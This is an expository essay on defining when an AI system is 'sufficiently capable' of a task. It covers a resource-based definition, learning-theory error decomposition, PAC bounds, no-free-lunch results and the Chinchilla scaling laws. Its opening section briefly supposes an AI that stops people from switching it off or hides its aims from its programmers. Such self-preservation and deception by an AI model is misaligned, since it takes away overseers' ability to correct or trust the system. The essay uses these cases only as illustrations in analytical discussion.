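# What it means for an intelligent system to be sufficiently capable of a task

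## The phrase "sufficiently capable" and the proposal to define it by resources

An artificial intelligence (AI) system's capability is what it can do, such as translate a contract or find the flaw in a program. Much of the argument about AI concerns systems that nobody has built yet, so writers cannot list their abilities. They write that a "sufficiently capable" or "sufficiently advanced" system would behave in a certain way. The phrase does not specify what the system must be capable of or how capable is enough. One proposal defines how capable is enough by the system's flexibility, the computation that goes into it and the data it learns from, all of which engineers can at least try to measure.

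In *Sufficiently advanced Artificial Intelligence*, the AI-safety theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2017) calls an AI sufficiently advanced when it is smart enough for the problem under discussion to arise. For example, nobody needs to worry that a system will stop people from switching it off until it knows that it has an off-switch and that pressing the switch would keep it from its other goals. A chess program knows neither of these things, however well it plays. The standard therefore depends on the problem under discussion. To hide its aims from its programmers, a system would also need to know something about what they expect to see and how they would react if they saw something else.

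*Advanced agent properties*, another page on Arbital, adds a second condition to the off-switch case. The system must also plan backwards from its goals to its actions, across many subjects, because knowing about the switch would change nothing in a system that never acts on such knowledge. The page treats "advanced" as a placeholder and gives no set of necessary and sufficient conditions for it, because if a program is building a shell of machinery around a star, it hardly matters whether it fits a definition of intelligence. But the resulting thresholds are pieces of knowledge and habits of planning, so they describe what to look for in a system without giving a scale to measure how close it is to the off-switch threshold.

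### Model, parameters, compute, data and task

A spam filter illustrates the basic terms. The filter is a model, a mathematical function that takes an input (an email) and returns an output (junk or not junk). Its parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the function, such as one weight per word, high for "lottery" and low for "grandmother". During training, a computer sets these numbers by going through examples and adjusting the weights whenever the filter gets one wrong. The examples are the data, in this case a few thousand old emails sorted by hand. Training compute is the arithmetic used to set the weights, and inference compute is the arithmetic the finished filter does on each new email.

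A large language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, has the same parts but far more of them. GPT-3, which OpenAI announced in 2020, had 175 billion parameters. Inference compute also matters more for a chatbot than for a spam filter, because the model can work through a hard question in many written steps before it answers, and each step requires arithmetic.

A task is a success condition together with the circumstances in which the system has to meet it. For example, a spam filter's task might be to catch 99 of every 100 junk emails, and lose at most one genuine email in a thousand, in the inbox of an English-speaking accountant. "Filter spam" alone is too vague to be a task in this sense. A filter that succeeds in the accountant's inbox may fail in a Portuguese inbox.

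Flexibility is the range of input-output functions that a model can represent, and the number of parameters is only a rough guide to it. Suppose the junk emails are exactly those that mention an attachment but carry none, or carry one without mentioning it. A filter that adds up one weight per feature and marks an email as junk if the total exceeds a cut-off cannot express this rule, whatever its weights. An email with neither feature scores zero and has to pass, so the cut-off must be at least zero. An email with only one of the features has to be marked as junk, so each weight must exceed the cut-off. An email with both features then scores even higher and is marked as junk, although it should pass. Adding weights for a thousand more words would not fix this, but adding a single negative weight for the combination of the two features would.

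### The resource definition

The proposal to define "sufficiently capable" by resources comes from the comments on *Are We Their Chimps?*, a LessWrong post by the pseudonymous writer soycarts (2025). soycarts argued that a sufficiently capable system with access to enough knowledge would come to identify with humans and act to preserve them. When a commenter remarked that chimpanzees do not have many rights, soycarts cited the primatologist Jane Goodall, who spent decades advocating for them, as a human precedent. A reader replied that Goodall's intelligence was not what led her to do this, since top mathematicians do not consistently become conservationists. soycarts conceded that the wording had blurred several concepts and tentatively proposed that an intelligent system S is sufficiently capable of a task X "given sufficient flexibility over its parameters P", enough compute C and enough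 data D.

The X does most of the repair. Capability is now relative to a task, and a mathematician can be sufficiently capable of advancing mathematics without being sufficiently capable of conserving the environment, which is soycarts's own example. The word "given" makes the three resources enough for X, and strictly no more than that. Yet soycarts also explains the mathematician's shortfall in conservation by a lack of P, C or D, and that explanation needs the converse, that nobody is sufficiently capable of X without them. Put in both directions, the resource definition is:

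**S is sufficiently capable of X if and only if S's flexibility, compute and data each reach what X requires.**

In symbols, P(S) ≥ P(X), C(S) ≥ C(X) and D(S) ≥ D(X), where the left side of each inequality is what the system has and the right side is what the task requires. The first inequality is shorthand, because flexibility is a range of functions and has no single size. It means that S can represent at least one function that does X.

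The three ingredients come from the scaling hypothesis, which soycarts says the formulation draws on. Branwen (2020) set it out in *The Scaling Hypothesis*, in response to GPT-3. It holds that simple networks with simple learning algorithms grow ever more intelligent as people give them more computation and more varied experience, with no need for ingenious design. According to the essay, if the model, the data and the compute are too small or too uniform, training stops at a solution that does well on the examples but misses important parts of the task.

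Setting separate minimums for P, C and D is a simplification, though. *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (2026) compares training to photography, with model size as the aperture and the amount of data as the exposure time. A good picture can come from a wide aperture and a short exposure or from a narrow aperture and a long one. If model size and data trade off like this, a task has no single data requirement that holds for models of every size. It is safer to treat "what X requires" as a boundary made up of many combinations of P, C and D, and to call a system sufficiently capable if it lies on or beyond that boundary.

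An earlier version of the idea, in *soycarts's Shortform*, used "parametrisation" to cover architectures, controllers and training methods as well as parameters, and a reader of the later post complained that stretching a familiar word in this way confuses people. If P includes everything about how a system is built, any failure can also be blamed on the wrong P, and no observation could count against the definition. Flexibility in the narrower sense, the range of functions a system can represent, avoids this problem. The original wording is also inconsistent about data. Elsewhere in the thread, soycarts ties capability to parameters and compute alone and treats data as the source of a system's knowledge, while the formula includes data in capability. The formula is clearer, as long as nobody then adds "and access to a great deal of knowledge" as a further condition.

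### One system, a recipe, or no limit at all

The definition can still express at least three different claims, depending on what S is and whose resources one counts.

On the trained-system reading, S is one particular model with fixed parameters, and the claim is that this model does X with a stated amount of inference compute. On the recipe reading, the claim is that a specified training procedure, network size, amount of compute and dataset will produce a model that does X. On the unlimited reading, the claim is that some system would do X if there were no limit on parameters, compute or data.

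Addition shows how much these can differ. Suppose the task is to give the correct sum of any two ten-digit numbers, of which there are about 8 × 10¹⁹ pairs. An engineer trains a small network on 50,000 worked sums, and it memorises them. Branwen describes this as the usual outcome when training is too slight, because networks learn memorised fragments fastest, and estimates that a network can probably store tens of thousands of memorised sums in the space the general method of addition would need. So the small network had room for the method but did not learn it. The engineer then trains a much larger network on far more sums until it learns the method, and compresses the result into a second network of the original small size.

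The second small network adds correctly, so the trained-system claim is true of it. The same claim is false of the first small network, which has just as many parameters and does just as much arithmetic per answer. The recipe claim is false for a network of this size and 50,000 sums, while the unlimited claim is true. Whether "a network this small" is sufficiently capable of addition therefore depends on which claim is meant. A defender of the resource definition can reply that the large network's data and compute should also count toward the second network's totals. That seems right, but it means that a system's C and D depend on its history and cannot be determined by inspecting the system.

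The unlimited reading is the most permissive of the three. It counts a machine that tries every combination as sufficiently capable of opening any safe, even if the search would take longer than the sun will last. Arbital describes such problems as a single inaccessible peak in a perfectly flat plain, and notes that even an advanced agent might do no relevantly better on them than a human. Even on this reading, some claims of sufficient capability are false. *On AI Scaling* gives the example of independent coin flips, where infinite parameters and data on past flips would not make the next flip any less uncertain.

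It is hard to tell which reading soycarts intended, because Goodall is one particular system, already "trained", while the scaling hypothesis is about recipes. The choice matters in practice, since a company deciding whether to release a model needs the claim about the trained system, and an investor deciding whether to fund the next, larger training run needs the claim about the recipe.

### When does "enough" mean something?

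A ladder is long enough for a roof if it is at least as long as the roof is high. This is informative because we can measure the roof before trying the ladder. If we could find the roof's height only by trying ladders until one reached, saying that a ladder was long enough would not explain why it reached.

The resource definition may also be circular. If P(X), C(X) and D(X) are defined as whatever amounts bring success, the schema reduces to the claim that a system succeeds at X when it has what it needs to succeed at X. In the mathematician example, nobody measured the mathematician's flexibility, compute or data, or worked out how much of each conservation requires. The only evidence of a shortage is that mathematicians do not, on the whole, conserve the environment, which is the fact the shortage is supposed to explain. Mathematicians may also just not have tried, which is a separate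 difficulty. If X is benevolence, the task soycarts had in mind for superintelligent machines, a circular "enough" would make it true by definition that a sufficiently capable system can be benevolent, but would leave open whether anybody will ever build such a system.

The worry also applies outside forum threads. GPT-3 could pick up a new task from a few examples in its prompt, which its 1.5-billion-parameter predecessor, GPT-2, largely could not do. Branwen suggests that GPT-2 was too small or too shallow, or perhaps had not trained for long enough on enough data. This explanation may well be correct, but it was made after the fact and does not establish which resource was lacking or by how much.

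Avoiding the circle requires stating the requirement independently of success, which is easy for some tasks. Suppose the task is to recall 10,000 telephone numbers of ten random digits each, given the owners' names. Each number carries about 33.2 bits of information, so the whole list carries about 332,000 bits. A network with 10,000 parameters of 16 bits each can hold at most 160,000 bits. If the numbers are stored nowhere else, the network must get some of them wrong, and we can know this before training it. A forecast can also avoid the circle, because it can turn out to be false. Branwen reports that GPT-3's error in predicting text fell roughly as researchers had projected from the results and resources of much smaller models. But the same essay could not provide a way to tell which abilities would appear at which level of error, and people usually put abilities in the place of X.

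The definition still has some content even if "enough" is left circular, because it names flexibility, compute and data as the only relevant resources. It implies that two systems equal in all three must be equally capable of X, however their training methods, tools or opportunities differ. That could be false, and one can look for counterexamples.

### Two tasks for Jane Goodall

soycarts supplied a good place to look. The comment with the formula sets two tasks side by side, both with Goodall as the system. One is to "meaningfully advocate for chimps rights", and soycarts counts her sufficiently capable of it. The other is to secure those rights "at scale and in perpetuity", and there soycarts counts her as falling short for want of sufficient P, C or D. Advocacy is an activity task, complete once somebody has performed the activity to the required standard. Securing rights is an outcome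 task, complete only when the world ends up in a certain state, with laws in force in many countries and later generations keeping them. The person is the same in both cases, with the same brain and the same decades of experience, and only the X changes. If the resource definition is right, there is some greater amount of flexibility, compute or data that would have carried her from the first task to the second.

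## Flexibility, data and compute in the theory of learning

Nobody has stated what either of Goodall's tasks requires, so it is hard to say whether more resources would have let her progress from one to the other. Learning theory, the mathematics of how well a program does on new cases after training on old ones, lets us state requirements for simpler tasks. It also treats flexibility, data and compute separately, because a shortage of each adds a different kind of error.

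### Three sources of error

In the spam filter example, a probability distribution P(x, y) describes how often each email x turns up with each correct label y, junk or genuine. A loss function scores each label the filter assigns, for instance 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one. The risk E(f) of a filter f is its average loss over all the email the inbox could receive. Nobody knows P, so the engineer trains the filter to reduce its average loss on n example emails instead.

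Bottou and Bousquet, in *The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning*, compare four filters:

- f\* is the best filter of any kind.
- f\*_F is the best filter in the family F of functions that the chosen model can represent.
- f_n is the member of F that does best on the n training examples.
- f̃_n is the filter that training actually returns. Its average loss on the training examples may exceed that of f_n by up to a tolerance ρ, because the engineer stopped early.

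The excess error is the distance in risk between f̃_n and f\*, and it is the sum of three gaps, each averaged over the random choice of training examples:

E(f̃_n) − E(f\*) = [E(f\*_F) − E(f\*)] + [E(f_n) − E(f\*_F)] + [E(f̃_n) − E(f_n)]

The first gap, the approximation error, comes from too little flexibility. The second, the estimation error, comes from too little data for a family of that size. The third, the optimisation error, comes from too little training compute.

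Suppose that the best filter of any kind mislabels 0.5% of emails, because even the recipient would be unsure about some of them. Among filters that add up one weight per word, the best mislabels 2.0%, the one that best fits the training examples mislabels 3.2%, and the one that training returned mislabels 3.5%. The excess error is 3.0 percentage points, of which 1.5 come from limited flexibility, 1.2 from limited data and 0.3 from limited compute. More emails and longer training cannot bring the excess of this kind of filter below one point, because its approximation error, the part due to limited flexibility, is already 1.5 points.

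This gives the resource definition its best mathematical form. The task X supplies the distribution, the loss function and a tolerance ε_X, and a system is sufficiently capable of X if and only if

**approximation error + estimation error + optimisation error ≤ ε_X.**

The formula fits the recipe reading because it averages over the training sets that the engineer might have drawn. The engineer can test whether one finished filter is good enough by trying it on fresh emails. If X limits the total error instead of the excess, X must also be at least E(f\*), here 0.5%, because no amount of resources can reduce the error below that, just as none can help predict a fair coin.

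Bottou and Bousquet also describe how the errors typically respond to the engineer's choices:

| | Larger family F | More examples n | Looser tolerance ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approximation error | falls | no change | no change |
| Estimation error | rises | falls | no change |
| Optimisation error | varies | varies | rises |
| Training time | rises | rises | falls |

A larger family lowers one error and raises another, so more flexibility is not always better. The only compute in the table is training time. Inference compute matters indirectly, because F can contain only functions that the finished model has enough compute to evaluate.

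An engineer chooses F, n and ρ to make the total error as small as possible within limits on examples and time. When time is the tighter limit, minimizing the training error less precisely can give a lower total error. Bottou and Bousquet show this for linear models with convex losses, where the training error has a single lowest point. Gradient descent goes through all n examples before each adjustment of the parameters. Stochastic gradient descent adjusts them after a single random example, and it approaches the exact minimum much more slowly. It still reaches a given excess error ε sooner when ε is small, because its training time grows like 1/ε, while that of gradient descent grows at least like (1/ε) log²(1/ε). Low error on the training examples matters only as a proxy for good performance on new ones, and the time saved by not finding the exact minimum is used to process more examples.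 The compute that X requires therefore depends on the training algorithm.

*Error Analysis of Deep Learning* (Jiao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses the same three errors for neural networks and shows how hard it is to control all three together. Much of the theory sets the optimisation error to zero by assuming that training finds the exact minimum. The survey's complete guarantees are for networks built from many small subnetworks side by side, trained by a method that keeps the parameters within fixed limits. For an ordinary large network, the inequality above mostly shows where the errors come from, and nobody can yet use it to compute them in advance.

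### What universal approximation theorems prove

The best-known theorems about neural networks concern only the approximation error. A feedforward network passes its input through layers of units. Each unit in a hidden layer (a layer between input and output) takes a weighted sum of its inputs and applies a fixed function to it, such as one that squashes any number into the range from 0 to 1. *Multilayer Feedforward Networks are Universal Approximators* (Hornik, Stinchcombe and White, 1989) proved that a single hidden layer of such units can approximate virtually any function of practical interest to any desired accuracy, given enough units. Cybenko (1989) independently proved a similar result for continuous functions whose inputs lie between 0 and 1. *Approximation Capabilities of Multilayer Feedforward Networks* (Hornik, 1991) showed that almost any bounded function can replace the squashing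 function, so this approximating power comes from the layered design.

The theorems show that a network with enough units and suitable weights can approximate any target function to any accuracy. The approximation error can therefore be made as small as X requires. In terms of flexibility alone, the unlimited reading of "sufficiently capable" is true of nearly every task that can be written as a function from inputs to outputs.

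Hornik and colleagues left open how many units a given accuracy requires. *Universal Approximation*, a set of course notes by Sutherland (2025), works out a simple case, where the target is a function of one number between 0 and 1 and its graph is never steeper than a slope M. The construction divides the interval into steps of width ε/M and gives each step a unit that switches on at its left edge and adds the change in the target since the last step. With about M/ε units, the network's output is a staircase that stays within ε of the target. For a slope of 10 and an accuracy of 0.01, that is about 1,000 units.

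With more inputs, the same idea needs one box for every combination of steps. At ten steps per input, two inputs need 100 boxes, ten inputs need 10 billion and a hundred inputs need 10¹⁰⁰, more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Sutherland points out that a cleverer proof would not help, because approximating arbitrary continuous functions requires exponentially large networks. But tasks with more structure need far smaller networks. For any yes/no function that a computer can evaluate in T steps, some network of size on the order of T² computes it. A quick program for X therefore sets an upper limit on the flexibility X requires, whether or not any network has ever succeeded at X, and the resource definition needed a requirement that is independent of success in this way.

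The theorems also don't show whether training will find the good setting. Finding the weights with the lowest training error is NP-hard, which means that a fast method for it would give fast methods for thousands of other problems for which none has been found in decades. Sutherland notes that this holds even for a single unit of a common kind, which passes on positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero, if the loss is the squared error. NP-hardness concerns the worst case, so gradient descent may still do well on the networks and data that people actually use, but there is no general guarantee that it will. Jiao and colleagues add that training can settle at a point where small adjustments no longer help, and that reaching such a point does not show how far the training error is from its lowest possible value. The small network that memorised its 50,000 sums could have added correctly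 with different weights, but training did not find them.

Hornik and colleagues concluded that any failure in practice must come from inadequate learning, too few hidden units or a target that the inputs do not fully determine. This only partly supports the resource definition. Having too few hidden units is a shortage of a resource, and a target that the inputs do not fully determine is the same case as the coin flip. But inadequate learning can result from too few examples, too little training time or a training method that fails even with plenty of both, and a faulty method is not a shortage of a resource.

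### How many examples are enough?

The computer scientist Leslie Valiant introduced probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, which quantifies how much data a learner needs. Let H be a set of candidate rules, called hypotheses. An algorithm PAC-learns H if, for every ε and δ between 0 and 1, there is a number m such that, given m independent, correctly labelled examples, the algorithm returns a rule whose error rate on new inputs is at most ε, with probability at least 1 − δ. The same m must work for every distribution of inputs and every true rule in H. "Approximately" refers to ε, and "probably" refers to δ, which allows for an unlucky draw of examples. Bottou and Bousquet report that Valiant called a problem learnable only if the algorithm also runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size.

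For a finite class, a short argument gives a sufficient m. Suppose a filter works from a list of 20 suspicious words, each switched on or off, and marks an email as junk if it contains any word that is on. There are 2²⁰ such filters, about a million, and suppose that one of them is exactly right for this inbox. The algorithm returns any filter that makes no mistake on the examples. It goes wrong only if a bad filter, with an error rate above ε, happens to get every example right. A bad filter gets one random example right with probability below 1 − ε, and all m of them with probability below (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). There are at most |H| bad filters, where |H| is the number of rules in the class, so the chance that any of them survives is below |H|e^(−εm). Requiring this to be at most δ and solving for m gives

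m ≥ (1/ε)(ln |H| + ln(1/δ)).

With ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, the formula gives 20 × (13.86 + 4.61), or about 370 examples, for the 2²⁰ filters. If the engineer doubles the list to 40 words, the class grows to 2⁴⁰ filters and the number of examples needed rises to about 647. Each extra on/off switch adds about 14 examples. The 10,000-parameter network from the telephone-number example, with 16 bits per parameter, has 2¹⁶⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible settings, for which the same formula gives about 2.2 million examples.

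So more flexibility raises the number of examples that guarantees success. Fewer examples might still be enough, because the formula adds up the risks from all the bad filters as if they never overlapped, and it has to hold for even the worst distribution. The formula therefore supports the "if" in the resource definition but not the "only if".

This difference matters most for large networks. According to *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024), the classical account suggests that some networks in practical use have too many parameters for learning to be possible. The classical account does not prove this, however. Jiao and colleagues explain that bounds based on the number of parameters can become vacuous once the parameters far outnumber the examples. A vacuous bound is true but useless, like a guarantee that a filter will mislabel no more than 300% of emails. Bounds based on the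 size of the weights can stay informative however wide the network is. The number of parameters is therefore only a rough guide to how much data a network needs, as it is to which functions the network can represent.

Unlimited flexibility makes PAC learning impossible. Sutherland shows that when a universal class (one that can approximate every continuous function) is used to choose between two labels, it can produce every labelling of every finite set of inputs. The examples then rule out neither label for a new input, and no number of examples m is enough for every target and distribution. Universality removes the approximation error but takes away control of the estimation error. A common remedy is to arrange the functions into increasingly large families and let the learner use a larger family as it gets more data.

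### Buying speed with examples

A result from the 1980s by Leonard Pitt and Valiant shows how the three resources can replace one another. A three-term DNF (disjunctive normal form) formula consists of three lists of conditions, and it classifies an email as junk if the email meets every condition on at least one list. Suppose the true rule for the inbox has this form, over 20 yes/no features of an email. Each list can require, forbid or ignore each feature, so there are at most 3⁶⁰ such rules. With the same ε and δ as before, the sample-size formula gives 1,411 examples.

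Finding a rule that fits the examples is the hard part. A program that tried all 3⁶⁰ rules at a billion a second would take more than a trillion years. Cleverer searches are faster, but finding a three-term rule can require solving a problem that is known to be hard, such as fitting exams into three sessions so that no student has two at once. To express that problem as a set of examples, each exam becomes a yes/no feature. Each exam also gets a junk example, with all features on except its own. Each pair of exams that share a student gets a genuine example, with all features on except those two. If a timetable exists, it gives a rule with one list per session, where each list requires the features of all the exams held in other sessions. Each exam's junk example then meets the list for that exam's session. The genuine example for a clashing pair meets no list, because no session holds both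 exams and every list therefore requires at least one of the two missing features. Conversely, any three-term rule that fits the examples can be turned back into a timetable.

A fast algorithm that learned three-term DNF formulas and returned its answer in that form would therefore solve the timetable problem, which is NP-hard, with only a small chance of error. Such an algorithm can exist only if RP = NP, which few computer scientists believe. NP contains the yes/no problems whose "yes" answers are quick to check given a solution. RP contains the yes/no problems that a fast program can solve using random choices, where the program never outputs a wrong "yes" and misses a true "yes" at most half the time.

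The solution is to give the learner more flexibility by letting it use 3-CNF formulas. A 3-CNF formula (for "conjunctive normal form") is a list of clauses, each with at most three alternatives, and an email is junk if it satisfies every clause. Any three-term DNF formula can be multiplied out into this form. For example, "(a and b) or (c and d) or e" becomes "(a or c or e) and (a or d or e) and (b or c or e) and (b or d or e)". Many 3-CNF formulas have no three-term DNF equivalent, so the new class is strictly larger.

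This larger class is easy to learn. With 20 features there are 9,920 possible clauses. The algorithm starts with all of them and strikes out every clause that some junk email in the examples fails to satisfy. All junk email satisfies the clauses of the true rule, so the algorithm never strikes those out, and the clauses that remain still reject every genuine email. However, there are 2⁹⁹²⁰ possible sets of clauses, for which the formula gives a sample size of about 137,600 examples, nearly a hundred times as many as before. Checking every clause against every example takes about 1.4 billion steps, which a laptop can do in minutes at most.

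The same task therefore has two sufficient combinations of resources. One uses the smaller family, 1,411 examples and possibly an enormous amount of compute, and the other uses the larger family, about 137,600 examples and very little compute. If we took the minimum of each resource separately, we would require only the smaller family, 1,411 examples and 1.4 billion steps. A system with exactly these resources would meet every minimum, but neither method would be sure to work for it. Treating the requirement as a frontier, meaning a boundary made up of combinations, avoids this mistake. Researchers estimate such frontiers for large language models by fitting curves to the results of many training runs.

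A system on or beyond the frontier may fall below it if its model is made larger but trained on the same examples, because surplus flexibility can raise the estimation error and the training time. Surplus data and compute do no harm, because the learner can leave them unused. The definition still works if it counts the most flexible family that the learner *could* use and allows the learner to choose a smaller one, as Bottou and Bousquet's engineer does.

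### No free lunch

No-free-lunch theorems show that no system that learns from examples can have enough flexibility, data and compute for every task at once. In one version, each input in a finite set has one of two possible labels, and a learner is trained on the correct labels for some of the inputs and tested on the rest. For any learner and any choice of training inputs, the error rate on the unseen inputs, averaged with equal weight over all possible labellings of the whole set, is exactly one half, the same as for guessing.

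Suppose an email has three features: whether it mentions an attachment, whether it has one and whether the sender is known. That makes eight kinds of email. A learner sees six of them with their labels and has to predict the labels of the other two. There are four ways to label those two, all consistent with what it has seen. Whatever the learner predicts, it gets both right in one case, one right in two cases and neither right in the last, for an average of one right out of two. More compute doesn't improve this average, and more data helps only by leaving fewer kinds of email unseen.

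For every learner, therefore, there is a task on which it does no better than guessing on unseen inputs, even though a simple table of answers would perform the task perfectly. Since no learner can be sufficiently capable of everything, a claim that a system is "sufficiently capable" needs to specify a class of tasks.

The usual reply is that the theorem averages over tasks nobody has. With 20 yes/no features there are about a million kinds of email, and so more than 2¹'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ways to label them. Fewer than 2¹'⁰⁰⁰ of these have a description shorter than 1,000 bits. Practically all the labellings in the average have no pattern, and their shortest description is close to a complete list of answers. The tasks that people care about are a tiny, highly structured subset, and the theorem doesn't rule out one learner doing well on all of them. This reply is right, so the theorem doesn't prove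 that general-purpose systems are impossible. But the reply depends on restricting the class of tasks, and nobody has defined "the tasks that people care about" well enough to prove things about them.

The eight emails also provide the counterexample to the resource definition that the previous section left open. Suppose the true rule is the earlier one, that an email is junk if it mentions an attachment or carries one, but not both. The two kinds of email left out of training both mention an attachment and come from a known sender, but only one carries the attachment. Two learners can each represent all 256 possible rules, see the same six emails and have the same ample compute. The first prefers rules that ignore as many features as possible. The true rule is the only one that fits the six emails and ignores any feature, so this learner gets both remaining emails right. The second treats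 every unfamiliar kind of email as genuine, so it gets one of them wrong. The first learner is therefore sufficiently capable of the task and the second is not, even though they have equal flexibility, data and compute.

The two differ in their inductive bias, which is a learner's preference among rules that fit the data equally well. Bottou and Bousquet assume for simplicity that a single member of the family fits the examples best, so their three errors do not capture this bias. Counting bias as part of flexibility would bring back the catch-all P that made the definition untestable, so it seems better to add it as a fourth item. A system is sufficiently capable of X when its flexibility, data and compute are sufficient *given its inductive bias*, and the frontier for X has a different shape for each way of learning.

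### A fixed distribution and a known measure of error

The mathematics assumes that training examples and future cases are independent draws from the same distribution. A spam filter that works well breaks this assumption, because spammers see their messages bounce and change their wording. The 370 examples therefore guarantee a low error rate only on the kind of email the inbox received before spammers adapted.

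*Can Generative AI Solve Your In-Context Learning Problem?* (Jesson, Beltran-Velez and Blei, 2024) offers a partial check of whether a language model can learn a task from examples in its prompt. It treats "can solve" as a property of the model, the examples and the task together. In one illustration, the language model Llama-2 7B correctly judges whether a line from a film review is positive, but does no better than chance at judging whether two medical questions mean the same thing. The test has the model continue the list of examples with invented ones, then compares the probabilities it assigns to these and to real examples it has not seen. If the real ones are consistently less probable, the model is probably unsuited to the task. The test can reveal a poor match without a full trial on the task, but it needs real examples from the distribution that the model will face.

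The theory also takes the loss function as given. This is easy to write down for spam, where losing an invitation might count as ten times worse than letting an advertisement through. But advocacy has no agreed measure of how far a speech falls short of the best possible one, and without such a measure the three errors have no values. Securing rights also violates the first assumption, because legislators and opponents respond to a campaign, and the cases an advocate meets next year depend on what she did this year.

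## What parameters, compute and data predict in practice

Researchers can measure a large language model's total error and how it changes as they add parameters and data, although they can't calculate the three errors separately in advance. This approach suits language modeling because, unlike advocacy, it has an agreed measure of error, called the loss. The model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text, and its loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. A loss of 1.94 is equivalent to choosing among about seven (e^1.94) equally likely tokens.

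### The Chinchilla law

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 language models with 70 million to over 16 billion parameters on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. They fitted the final losses with the formula

**L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β**

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. E is the loss of an ideal predictor, which is above zero because text is partly unpredictable. The second term is the approximation error of a model with N parameters. The third combines the estimation and optimisation errors, because the models mostly saw each token only once, so that more data also meant longer training.

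Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes about C = 6ND arithmetic operations. For each token, each parameter needs one multiplication and one addition to make a prediction, and about four more operations to work out how to adjust the parameters. When a model sees its data once, N and D therefore determine the training compute, so only two of the three resources in the definition can vary freely.

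Hoffmann and colleagues used their results to find the best split of a fixed compute budget between parameters and data. Their lab's earlier model, Gopher, had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. For a similar amount of compute, they trained Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla did better than Gopher on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, so parameter count alone would have predicted the wrong ranking. Chinchilla scored 67.5%, over seven percentage points more.

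For Chinchilla, the formula gives a loss of 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163, or about 1.94. If the task is to reach the same loss with a model a tenth of the size, the second term rises to 0.183, which leaves 0.064 for the third. Getting the third term that low takes about 40 trillion tokens, or 28 times Chinchilla's data, and 2.8 times its training compute. At about 2.9 billion parameters, the second term alone equals 0.247, the full amount by which Chinchilla's loss exceeds E, so no amount of data would let a smaller model match Chinchilla.

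This looks like what the resource definition needs, a frontier for X that someone can state before training the smaller model. Unfortunately the constants were wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the data points from the colours of a graph in the original paper and fitted the formula again. They got E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658. The original team confirmed that its fitting program had stopped too early. Rounding β from 0.2849 to 0.28 had made the published version worse still. Applying the three sets of constants to the same example gives:

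| | Published, rounded | Published, unrounded | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted loss of Chinchilla | 1.94 | 1.92 | 1.97 |
| Tokens a 35-billion-parameter model needs to match it | 2.4 trillion | 2.6 trillion | 3.6 trillion |
| Tokens a 7-billion-parameter model needs | 40 trillion | 106 trillion | no amount suffices |
| Smallest model that could match it | 2.9 billion | 3.9 billion | 10.7 billion |

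The three versions agree to within 3% on Chinchilla's loss, but they disagree on whether the model a tenth the size can match it at all. Even the corrected constants are imprecise; B, for example, has a standard error of 1,293. 40 trillion tokens is also about 80 times more than any of the original models were trained on, so the "no amount suffices" result isn't certain either.

Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, measured how much long-range forecasts differ between curves that fit the same data about equally well. They took four sets of training runs from the literature and searched for other constants that fit each set at least as well as those from the standard procedure. When they extended the curves to 300 times the largest training compute in the data, equally good fits differed by a factor of 14 to 146 in the compute they predicted was needed to reach the same loss.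 Part of this spread arises because the standard procedure misses the best fit, but on synthetic data, two fits within 1% of the optimum still differed 75-fold.

The formula itself may also be slightly wrong. *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026) compared several formulas on seven large runs that used 1.7 to 5.4 times as much compute as the largest runs in the fitted data. Two newer formulas predicted the results substantially better than Chinchilla's did. For a target loss, C(X) can therefore be forecast fairly well at a few times the compute of existing runs, but the forecast may be off by one or two orders of magnitude at 300 times.

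*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that the Chinchilla ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter is best only for getting the lowest loss from a fixed training budget. In the corrected fit, the 35-billion-parameter model takes about 30% more compute to train than Chinchilla but half as much per token to run. The savings offset the extra training compute after about 2.5 trillion tokens of use. The best point on the frontier therefore depends on how much people will use the model.

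### From loss to tasks

People rarely want a low loss for its own sake. In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) distinguish a model's performance, a hard metric such as loss, from its capabilities, such as the real-world problems it can solve. They write that performance improves continuously, while capabilities may emerge abruptly and are harder to predict.

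*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) presents the best-known evidence for abrupt gains. It defines an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. On a test of short sums and multiplications, GPT-3 scored close to zero until it reached 13 billion parameters and 2 × 10²² training operations, and then its score jumped. The score of Google's LaMDA jumped only at 68 billion parameters and 10²³ operations, about five times as much compute.

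Another case from Wei and colleagues shows that it can be hard to tell what a model lacked when it failed. Even the largest GPT-3 did no better than chance on Word in Context, a test of word meanings, and its developers suspected the architecture or the training objective. Google's PaLM, a much larger model without such design changes, later did better than chance with 540 billion parameters and 2.5 × 10²⁴ training operations. A different design might still have succeeded at a smaller scale. Wei and colleagues also note that the scale at which an ability appears is not fixed, and that better data could lower it.

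Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2023 that such jumps come from the way researchers score the tests. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the debate, describes their argument as resting on nonlinear metrics such as accuracy, which can hide gradual progress. Suppose a model gets each digit of a ten-digit sum right with the same probability, independently of the others. Steady improvement on single digits then looks like a sudden ability to add. As that probability rises from 0.7 to 0.8, 0.9 and 0.99, the chance that the whole sum is right goes from 3% to 11%, 35% and 90%.

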